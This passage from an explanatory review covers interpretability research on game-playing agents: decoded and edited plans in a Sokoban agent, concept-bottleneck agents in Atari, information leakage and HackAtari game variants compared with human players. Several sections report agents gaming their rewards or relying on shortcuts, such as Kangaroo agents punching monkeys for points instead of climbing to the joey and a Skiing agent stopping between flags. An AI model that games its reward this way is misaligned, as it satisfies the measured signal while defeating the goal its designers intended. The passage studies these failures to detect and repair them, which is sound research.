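| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the probe scores, which can be high even for information that a network never uses. The researchers used the concept's meaning to choose the edit and predict which route the agent would take. The agent usually took that route and still solved the puzzle. After a few steps, the decoded maps also showed the rest of the long route, although the researchers had written only its first arrow.

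The random vectors succeeded more often than one might expect, and their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points between vectors. Disturbing the short route at every step is apparently sometimes enough to drive the agent off it, regardless of what the disturbance represents. The researchers therefore also tried writing only arrows on the long route, without any "never". The success rate fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The figures above 90% thus depend heavily on blocking the short route, and the lower figures for boxes may be better evidence that the arrows themselves steer the agent.

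Another experiment is harder to explain as disturbance alone, because the edit helped the agent. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent would block by pushing a box too soon, and without extra time the agent solved none of them. They then wrote one arrow on the entrance square, showing the agent walking into the corridor. Given enough ticks, the plan would have grown backward to include this arrow. With the arrow in place, the agent could solve levels that it had always failed. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, this edit worked well, but an arrow for pushing the near box aside did no better than a random vector.

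### A stricter test

Levels built around two clear routes are an easy test. Taufeeque and colleagues tried edits on 24,000 situations from hard levels, changing the direction represented at the current square of a box or of the agent. Each edit set the chosen direction to a fixed strength and cancelled the others. The box then moved as instructed 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from instructions that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a situation as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious dead end.

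For the agent's own direction, the same two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, far below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues found. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square, which left arrows elsewhere that contradicted the edit, while Bush and colleagues suppressed the whole competing route. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed for the direction in which the agent leaves a square, which Bush and colleagues had found harder to read than the direction from which it enters. And when the agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box largely determines where the agent goes.

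### The mechanism behind the arrows

A probe combines many activations, so it doesn't show how the network produces a plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) examined each of the network's 96 channels, which each form a map of the board. They found that 20 channels mark the squares from which a box will move in a particular direction, 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 channels the path channels.

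To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path channels.

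Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. For the agent's channels, direct edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe edits 20.7%. For the box channels, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this comes mainly from the agent's channels, because the gap for boxes is close to the margin of error.

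The weights that connect these channels explain how the arrows spread:

1. The first weights switch on a few squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights copy an arrow to the next square along its direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker ones let the route turn, so it tends to run straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route.
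4. The same copying weights carry those negative values back along a failed route and erase it, which gives an alternative the chance to grow.
5. Where two directions compete on one square, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the fourth step in a level where a route growing backward from the target ran into a wall. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the route and planned straight through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, wherever a planned square had suddenly weakened next to a negative one. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones.

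The separate channels for distant moves also handle a case that the original concepts don't cover. The push-direction concept records only the next push from a square, but two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one once the first box has passed.

### Other networks and another game

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks from different random weights. Using an automatic labelling method, they found similar path channels and the weights that extend routes in all four. Most also showed the competition between directions.

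Bush and colleagues found signs of the same kind of planning in a more common type of network, with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. Its map of box pushes became more accurate until about the tenth block, and its map of the agent's steps until about the sixteenth. This order makes sense if the network first plans where the boxes should go and then how the agent must walk.

The results were weaker in Mini PacMan, where an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes for approach direction found little, and a version limited to the next 16 steps worked only moderately well. The decoded routes often led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, so the agent may be planning towards such objects rather than a fixed number of steps ahead. Researchers have not yet edited these routes to see whether the agent follows them.

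### Levels unlike those of training

Bush and colleagues also decoded plans in levels that differed from the training levels. With five or six boxes instead of four, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. It did so even in levels with no agent, where no move was possible, though in some of these the plan later faded for unknown reasons. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network planned another. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to it in three of the five levels they show and kept the old route in the other two. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that the network can plan in such levels but not how often it does.

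Larger levels provide actual success rates. The last part of the network accepts only boards of the original size, 10 by 10 squares with the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced it with a small readout that works at any size. On a public collection of levels, with up to 1,000 steps for each, the modified agent solved:

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| Within the original size | 221 of 486 (45%) |
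| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. Bigger levels are usually harder puzzles too, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from size alone. The readout also chose the original network's move only 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels, so some failures may come from the readout rather than the plan.

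A simpler test isolates the effect of distance by using zig-zag levels, where the box has one long, obvious route. The agent solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it stood still first. It failed because the arrows in its path channels grew fainter with each square along the route until they disappeared. In training, boxes and targets had never been far apart, so the copying weights had only become strong enough for short routes.

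This diagnosis suggested a repair, which was to multiply the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. With no further training, the agent could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. A similar increase let it solve a 40 by 40 version of another level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. Larger increases left the plan stuck in a wrong route. The network's rule for extending a route therefore still works on larger boards, but the signal is too weak there without the increase. Success rates alone would not have distinguished a faulty rule from a weak signal.

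### Plans or rules of thumb?

Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result guide what it does. The probes and edits support the first and third conditions well. The evidence for the second is weaker because it came mainly from watching the maps change, and a route can disappear without any evaluation of where it leads. One could therefore object that the agent is using a set of learned heuristics that produces something like a plan.

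In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the agent does not search in the usual sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. Also, the levels where extra time helped were not the ones where a standard search program must examine the most positions.

In their study of the weights a year later, Taufeeque and colleagues moved closer to Bush and colleagues' view. Copying an arrow to the next square amounts to predicting where a push will take the box, and the negative values at walls rule out impossible moves. The activations also work somewhat like a value, since targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the stronger route wins. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

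Together, these steps let the agent propose routes, test them against obstacles and discard the ones that fail, even in levels it never met in training. Each step is a simple local rule that could still be called a heuristic, but this is now a much weaker objection to saying that the agent plans. It is still unclear how the agent chooses between two routes that both work.

Every step reduces the agent's reward, so shorter routes are better, and the agent normally takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it chooses them by comparing lengths. They wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The agent apparently prefers whichever route connects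 first, which is usually the shorter one. Saying that the agent chooses the shortest route would therefore predict its behaviour well in ordinary levels, but would be wrong about how it chooses.

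## Pong: an agent that must decide with named concepts

In Sokoban, researchers had to search a trained network for concepts and then edit its activations to see whether the agent used them. Designers can also build the concepts in from the start with a concept bottleneck, which makes the model decide from named concepts alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on images. One part of their model, g, turns an image x into concept values, and another part, f, turns those values into an answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). For an x-ray of a knee, g estimates ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and f grades the arthritis from 0 to 3. For a photograph of a bird, g estimates 112 attributes such as wing colour, and f chooses among 200 species. They trained the two parts in three ways:

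- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept values, as people labelled them.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, to minimise the error of the answer plus λ times the error of the concepts.

| Model | X-ray grading error | Birds misclassified | Birds misclassified, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
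| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The last column shows how the models did when they could not rely on the background to identify the bird. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. Many species have black wings, so "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor guide to whether a bird had them. The concepts helped, but the models still got almost half the birds wrong. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on which concepts the designer picks.

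A bottleneck also lets people correct the model. When the researchers replaced the model's estimates of just two concepts with a radiologist's values, the x-ray error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

### From images to agents

Properties of single objects are rarely enough for playing a game, where what matters is usually how objects stand to each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore added relations. They trained agents on nine Atari games, including Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Their agents work in steps:

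1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as colour, size, and position now and a moment ago.
2. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, or an object's speed.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm called VIPER then fits a decision tree to the network's choices. The tree compares one number at a time with a threshold until it arrives at an action.

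Anyone can then read the path that led to a decision. In one Skiing position, for example, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, the agent's decision depends on the vertical distance between the two paddles. In an invented example, the agent's paddle is at 130, the opponent's at 100 and the ball at 104, measured in pixels down from the top of the screen. The formulas put the opponent 30 pixels and the ball 26 pixels above the agent. The tree outputs "up" because the opponent is more than 8 pixels above the agent. This is the right move, because the ball is also above the agent. But if the opponent stays at 100 while the ball drops to 160, the distance between the paddles is still 30, so the agent still moves up and misses the ball.

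### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found from the tree that their agent largely ignored the ball. They then studied the opponent's movement and discovered that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%, and two rank-based measures gave 99.5% and 96.4%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore almost always lined up with the ball.

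The researchers suggest that the agent prefers the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. That could explain the behaviour of agents that learn from pixels, but it is a less obvious explanation for the concept agents, which received positions from the game's memory.

They also trained ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels and have no concept layer. Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, highlighted both paddles and the ball for these agents, so they seemed to be playing sensibly. To check, the researchers took the deep agents and the concept agents, all trained on ordinary Pong, and tested them on two altered versions from a larger collection of modified Atari games. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays, and both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

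The importance maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, but they could not show that the agents were using it instead of the ball.

A deep network might also fail on a screen without an opponent simply because it saw nothing like it in training. The other altered game avoids this problem because the opponent stays visible and each frame looks ordinary. The only change is that the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which breaks the link between its paddle and the ball. Delfosse and colleagues cite the results from both games as evidence against the importance maps.

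The researchers repaired the concept agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent could play against a visible or an invisible opponent because it never receives the opponent's position. It also played as well as before in ordinary Pong, winning by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the original agent. It wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. The two scores are so close that nobody could have detected the original agent's shortcut from them.

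Another repair left the opponent in and gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. They also had an easier start, because a beginner made a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

### Kangaroo: when the reward itself misleads

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. But she earns more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys, so the agents learned to do that. Deleting a concept would not help, because the agents are doing what they are rewarded for. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the agent is rewarded for the intended goal but learns a different one, as in the game CoinRun.

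Delfosse and colleagues instead used the concepts to write an additional reward for moving up, and for moving left on some floors and right on others. With this reward, the agent completed the level every time. However, the reward specifies much of the route, so the result shows that people can steer such an agent, but not that the agent worked out the purpose of the game.

Rewards built from named concepts can also lead to unintended behaviour. In Skiing, the agent has to pass between pairs of flags, but gets feedback on its success only at the end. The researchers first rewarded it for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed.

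### Scores and costs

The table shows average scores over three training runs. "Guided" means a person removed concepts and actions that seemed unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Concepts, unguided | Concepts, guided | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
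| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Deciding from concepts doesn't have to make an agent worse. Delfosse and colleagues list Boxing as a game where their agents beat the deep agent, but only the unguided agents did. The comparison also depends on the version of the games. These scores come from a newer version, which sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random. In the older version, the same kind of deep agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix.

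The main drawback is that the method needs almost perfect information about objects. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera can't do. To simulate a worse object extractor, they hid 5% of the objects and shifted the others by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but they ran this test on the neural networks, not the trees. Some things, such as the maze in Ms. Pacman, also don't fit into a list of objects.

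People also have to choose the relations. When the researchers removed them and left only the objects' properties, the neural version got worse in one game out of nine and the tree version in six. A network can learn to subtract one height from another, but a tree that compares single numbers with thresholds needs a long series of comparisons to approximate "the ball is above my paddle".

### Who chooses the concepts?

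Decision-relevant selection, the automatic method of Raman and colleagues, treats a set of concepts as a state abstraction, a rule that sorts situations into groups and makes the agent treat each group as a single situation. In principle, a set is sufficient if the same action is best in every situation in a group. Their bound on how much reward the agent can lose assumes a stricter condition, that each action has nearly the same value in every situation in a group.

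The method starts from an agent trained without concepts. It records that agent's play and estimates the value of each action in each situation. For every pair of situations, it then computes D, the largest difference in any action's value between the two. Finally, it looks for the set of k concepts that minimises the total D over the pairs the set fails to separate. If any set of k concepts can separate at least three quarters of the pairs that call for different actions, the chosen set must do so too.

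Pong shows both how this works and where it can fail. Suppose the method may choose only one of two concepts:

| Situation | Ball above paddle | Opponent above paddle | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Up |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Down |
| 3: the opponent has stopped moving | 0 | 1 | Down |

Ordinary play consists almost entirely of situations 1 and 2. Either concept separates them, so both count as sufficient and nothing in the method favours the one about the ball. In situation 3, "opponent above paddle" has the same value as in a situation that calls for the opposite move. A set of concepts is therefore sufficient only for the kinds of situation in the recorded play. Raman and colleagues' 228 candidate concepts for Pong include the opponent's position, and they tested the agents only on the ordinary game.

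They compared decision-relevant selection with three simpler rules: picking concepts at random, those that vary most, or those that best account for the action values one at a time. Each rule chose a quarter of the candidates. When the agent received the true concept values, decision-relevant selection beat the best of the other rules by 159% in balancing a pole, 44% in dosing insulin for a simulated patient, 28% in a grid world and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In the grid world, it chose three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the two non-random rules left out.

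When a network estimates the concepts, its errors can make two different situations look alike. If a concept has different true values in two situations and each estimate is right with probability p, the estimates differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.905 for p = 0.95. Two such concepts with independent errors separate the situations with probability 1 − 0.095², or about 0.991. A variant of the method accounts for these errors, so it may choose concepts that would be redundant if the estimates were perfect. With estimated concepts, the method and its variant both matched or beat the simpler rules in all four games tested, including Pong.

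For the bird photographs, researchers usually use 112 of the 312 available attributes, which people selected by hand. Decision-relevant selection picked the same 112, but so did the rule that picks the most variable concepts, so this result is little evidence that considering decisions helps.

### Information that leaks past the bottleneck

A bottleneck explains a decision only if each concept value carries no more information than its name describes. Learned concept values often carry more, which researchers call leakage. For example, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate two concepts for handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. A second network used only the two estimates to tell odd digits from even ones. It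 was right 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without leakage.

This was possible because the estimates were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Estimates of 0.02 and 0.001 for "is a 4" both mean "no", but the difference between them reflects how much the image resembles a 4, which is also a clue to which other digit it is. The network that estimated the concepts had finished learning before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward it for passing on information useful for that task.

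Joint training adds such an incentive. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. They measured how often a model ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. A model using only the true values of the two concepts can score at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its estimates of those concepts also contained information about the third number.

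Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. If C is a concept's true value, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the correct answer, there is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. For the digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. A result of zero would not rule out leakage, because a weak model can leak and still stay below the limit.

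Leakage can also undermine corrections, because a person who replaces an estimate with the true value also deletes any other information the estimate carried. Koh and colleagues saw this in a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight in training. Replacing its estimates with the true concept values made its answers slightly worse.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottlenecks, which round each estimate to yes or no. Rounding removes the leak in the digit example, but it is not enough when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together carry a good deal of information about the image.

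Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model can't recognise reptiles well if its list leaves out "scales". On this view, leakage is harmless if the model still answers correctly when a person sets all the concepts, and training can aim for that directly. This is a reasonable position if the goal is an accurate model that accepts corrections.

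It is less convincing if the goal is to find and remove shortcuts. Deleting the opponent worked in Pong because fixed formulas computed every concept, so "height of the ball" could contain nothing else. If a network had learned the concepts jointly with the policy, the value labelled "ball" might also have encoded the opponent's position. The agent could then have kept its shortcut after the deletion, while the tree appeared to show that it was watching the ball.

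Leakage may also have affected Raman and colleagues' results with estimated concepts. They passed the network's raw scores to the policy without rounding them, to preserve information. Leakage could help explain why their method did well in Pong with estimated concepts even though it did poorly with the true ones.

### Teams of agents

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a design that deliberately lets information bypass the bottleneck. In their game of tag, a team of robots defends a location against attackers and removes them by tagging them. Five kinds of concept describe the attackers: whether one is in range, which one to pursue, the team's strategy, and each attacker's relative direction and distance.

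One version of the defenders decides using all five concepts. Another uses only the first three, plus a side channel that passes on other information. A third uses no concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues trained all three in simulation, then ran the two-against-two game 20 times with each version on real robots. In the corrected games, a program replaced every wrong concept value with the true one.

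| Defenders' wins | Simulation, 2 v 2 | Simulation, 3 v 3 | Simulation, 5 v 5 | Robots, 2 v 2 | Robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five concepts | 83% | 74% | 78% | 25% | 95% |
| Three concepts and side channel | 51% | 55% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | 16% | 31% | 35% | – |

The rise from 25% to 95% shows that the fault on the real robots lay in the part of the network that estimates the concepts, since the part that chooses actions from them still worked. Without a bottleneck, it would have been hard to tell which part had failed. The team without concepts won 35% of its games on the robots, but it did so by driving in circles and tagging constantly, regardless of what the attackers did.

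Corrections didn't help the team with the side channel. Zabounidis and colleagues expected this, since nobody can correct the information that passes through a side channel. But this team also lacked the concepts for direction and distance. The five-concept team won only 20% of its games on the robots when the researchers left those two concepts uncorrected. The missing concepts alone could therefore explain the failure.

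Changing a single concept changed the agents' behaviour in the way the concept's name suggests. When the researchers set "in range" to true, the defenders tried to tag much more often. When they set the concept for the attackers' strategy to "left", the defenders moved to that side.

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents without human concepts. The agents control units in the combat game StarCraft II, and each has 16 learned concepts. Training pushes these concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct what the agent sees. The researchers name them afterwards, much as they would name a sparse autoencoder's features. For each feature of the agent's view, such as "enemy 3" or "own state", they measure how strongly each concept affects its reconstruction. They then name concepts after features, choosing the matches that maximise the total effect without giving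 any concept two names. The Go agent in *Prism* also has learned concepts, but its designers identify them by number.

The trained team of three units won every game against five enemies. Sun and colleagues then switched off one concept at a time, for ten games each. The team lost every game when either "enemy 3" or "own state" was off, but still won 80% to 90% of games when either of the two concepts named after teammates was off.

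The agents clearly use these concepts, but lost games don't show that the names are right. The matching gives each feature its own concept even if several concepts share that feature's information. The name "enemy 3" would have better support if the team without that concept neglected that enemy but still fought the others properly. Sun and colleagues do have some evidence for the name "enemy 1". Over one game, the concept's activation fell as that enemy moved away, recovered when it came close, and dropped sharply when it died.

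These concepts also leave plenty of room for leakage. Each is a list of 16 numbers, so the layer holds 256 numbers, all computed from only 64 numbers in the agent's memory. The layer's size therefore doesn't force the agent to discard information that the concepts' names don't cover.

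## Simplified Atari games: testing agents where people keep their scores

The altered Pong games that showed the agents relied on the opponent's paddle come from a collection that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HackAtari*. In May 2025, the same group used a larger version of the collection to find out how common such failures are, and also had people play the altered games.

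Comparing agents with human players makes an agent's failure easier to interpret. An agent may do worse when the ball in Pong moves twice as fast because the game has become harder. But if it fails on a version that people find no harder, difficulty is a poor explanation, and the group concludes that the agent had relied on a shortcut rather than the concepts people use.

In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and a person playing watches for cars about to hit it. If all the cars stop, that danger is gone, so an agent that used the same concept should cross more often.

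### Editing the game's memory

An Atari console stores a game's changing state, such as positions, colours and lives, in 128 bytes of memory. HackAtari overwrites some of these bytes while the game runs. If one byte holds a car's horizontal position, writing the same number into it after every frame stops the car. The game still draws the screen and applies its other rules.

Three of the variants show how small the changes can be:

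- **Freeway:** all the cars stand still.
- **Frostbite:** the player hops across a river on drifting blocks of ice to build an igloo. The variant holds the blocks in a fixed, easy layout.
- **Space Invaders:** the shields that protect the player's cannon stand one or three pixels further to the right.

The method can only change what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, for example, it can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, as Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari*, which rebuilds the games as editable programs.

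### The experiment

By 2025 the collection had more than 224 variants of 33 games, and the group tested 32 of these variants in 17 games. The agents were trained only on the original games. Four of the six main algorithms, DQN and its descendants C51, MDQN and i-DQN, learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. All six work from pixels. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version without learning from them.

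The group recruited 160 people online for the human study and kept the data from the 128 who finished and played properly. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variant for 15 minutes.

To compare scores across games, the group subtracts what random play would earn. With S for a player's score and R for the random score, the change is

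((S − R in the variant) − (S − R in the original)) / |S − R in the original|

A value of −100% means that the player does no better than random play in the variant. The table gives the median over the 15 games in the human study, calculated from the published scores. C51 has results for only ten of them.

| Player | Median change |
|---|---|
| People | +99% |
| IMPALA | −83% |
| MDQN | −92% |
| DQN | −95% |
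| i-DQN | −96% |
| PPO | −98% |
| C51 | −100% |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell by 5% in Bank Heist and 37% in Ms. Pacman, where the variant is a different maze.

These percentages don't show how weakly the people played. In Pong, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 in the variant, a change of −86%, while people's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a change of +55%. Both percentages are relative to the player's original lead over random play, which scores −20.6. DQN lost nearly all of its lead, but it ended up only slightly below the people, who scored low in both versions.

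### Agents that receive objects and relations

The group also tested agents that receive objects instead of pixels. The table compares scores for people, PPO trained on pixels, and an agent that, like the concept-bottleneck agents described for Pong, decides from relations between objects.

| Game | Change | People | Pixels | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player looks like a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 116 → 116 |
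| Asterix | Player is Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 883 → 4,000 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 720 → 108 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 51 → 0 |
| Boxing | Player is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 30 → 41 |
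| Frostbite | Ice in an easy layout | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Ms. Pacman | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,620 → 90 |
| Pong | Opponent stops after its shot | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 16 → 17 |
| River Raid | Shooting works only when needed | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 2,230 → 2,741 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 293 → 0 |
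| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 335 → 266 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 11,550 → 11,250 |

The relational agent's median change was −1%, excluding Kangaroo, where it never scored. It roughly kept or improved its score in eight games and lost more than 80% in five. An agent given only a list of objects and their positions had a median change of −96%, hardly better than PPO from pixels.

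The relational agent's advantage is smaller than these medians suggest. It started from very low scores in several games, including Amidar and Breakout, so its scores had less room to fall. Its Pong result also differs from the earlier concept agent's, which followed the opponent's paddle and failed when the opponent stopped. People may have already repaired the version tested, in which case the score reflects their correction as well as the design.

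Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, consider it unfair to compare such agents with pixel agents, because such agents are given the objects and pixel agents are not. When they made a relational agent find the objects in the picture for itself, its score in ordinary Boxing fell from 93 to 65, but its score in Pong hardly changed.

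### When the variant removes the reward

Some variants test whether an agent learned the designer's goal rather than whether it uses a particular concept. In Kangaroo, where agents learn to punch monkeys instead of climbing to the joey, removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. An agent that then scores 0 never learned to climb, but it had done what its reward favoured. The same probably holds for Seaquest, where players earn points both by shooting enemies and by rescuing divers.

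Before playing, people read a page explaining the game's objective, scoring and controls, which gave them an advantage unrelated to how they see the game. Someone who knows that the kangaroo is looking for her joey will climb when the monkeys disappear, whereas the agents had only the reward to go by.

*JAXtari* acknowledges that some modifications change a game's objective, difficulty or best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. It recommends reporting these variants separately from those that change only the game's appearance.

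### Changes that people don't notice

A variant that looks trivial to a person may be very unusual for a network. PPO received each frame as a small grey picture, so a red boxer who stands out on a colour screen may be hard to tell from the background. Results from agents that received the objects' outlines instead of their colours support this explanation. One scored 96 in both versions of Boxing, and 259 and 256 in the two versions of Breakout. The pixel agents' scores therefore collapsed in these games more because of how the agents find the player and the ball than because of how they decide where to move.

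The group answers this objection mainly by testing an agent that receives a correct list of objects. This agent should do well if unfamiliar pictures are the whole problem, but its score fell from 31 to 0 in Freeway, from 19 to −20 in Pong and from 2,821 to 60 in Frostbite. The researchers conclude that giving agents objects helps mainly against visual changes and doesn't eliminate shortcuts when the game's dynamics change.

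This answers the objection about pictures but not the broader one about novelty, because a car with zero speed is new to a network whether its input is pixels or coordinates. In ordinary Freeway the cars never stop, so an agent might correctly detect "a car is about to hit me" at every speed it has encountered and still give a meaningless answer at zero. It would then use the human concept in the original game but not in the variant.

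Two versions of Freeway help narrow this down. The cars stop at the edge of the screen in one version and in a different arrangement in the other, which people also played.

| Agent | Original | Stopped at the edge | Stopped elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 8 |
| MDQN | 34 | 40 | 0.4 |
| C51 | 32 | 34 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |

PPO, MDQN and C51 can all cross a road where nothing moves, so stationary cars alone don't cause the failure. The agents fail only when the cars stop in certain places, perhaps because they are waiting for a nearby car to pass. This is better evidence for a shortcut than the drop from 31 to 8 alone, because a player who understood that a stopped car is harmless would cross in both versions. The HackAtari study measured only scores. To test whether the agents are waiting for a car to pass, researchers could probe the network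 for "a car is approaching" in each version, then edit that part of the activations and see whether the chicken moves.

### What the human study can settle

The human results rule out harder gameplay in the variants as the explanation for most of the agents' failures. They are weaker evidence that people adapt immediately. Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the variant, and their scores are averages over that time, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. A fairer comparison would use each person's first attempt at the variant, or let the agents train on it too.

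With 128 people spread over 15 games, each result also comes from about eight or nine players, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the gain in any one game. In Frostbite, for example, the 95% confidence intervals are 167 to 2,834 for the original and 1,369 to 15,306 for the variant.

Prior knowledge gives people another advantage. The psychologist Gershman and co-workers observed that people can learn to play Atari games well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. People already know that a parked car won't run them over, but an agent trained on one game has never had a reason to learn what happens when cars stop. The comparison therefore can't show whether the agents fail because of their learning algorithm or because they lack experience outside the game, though it still shows that they fail where people succeed.

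### Training on variants, and the agents of 2026

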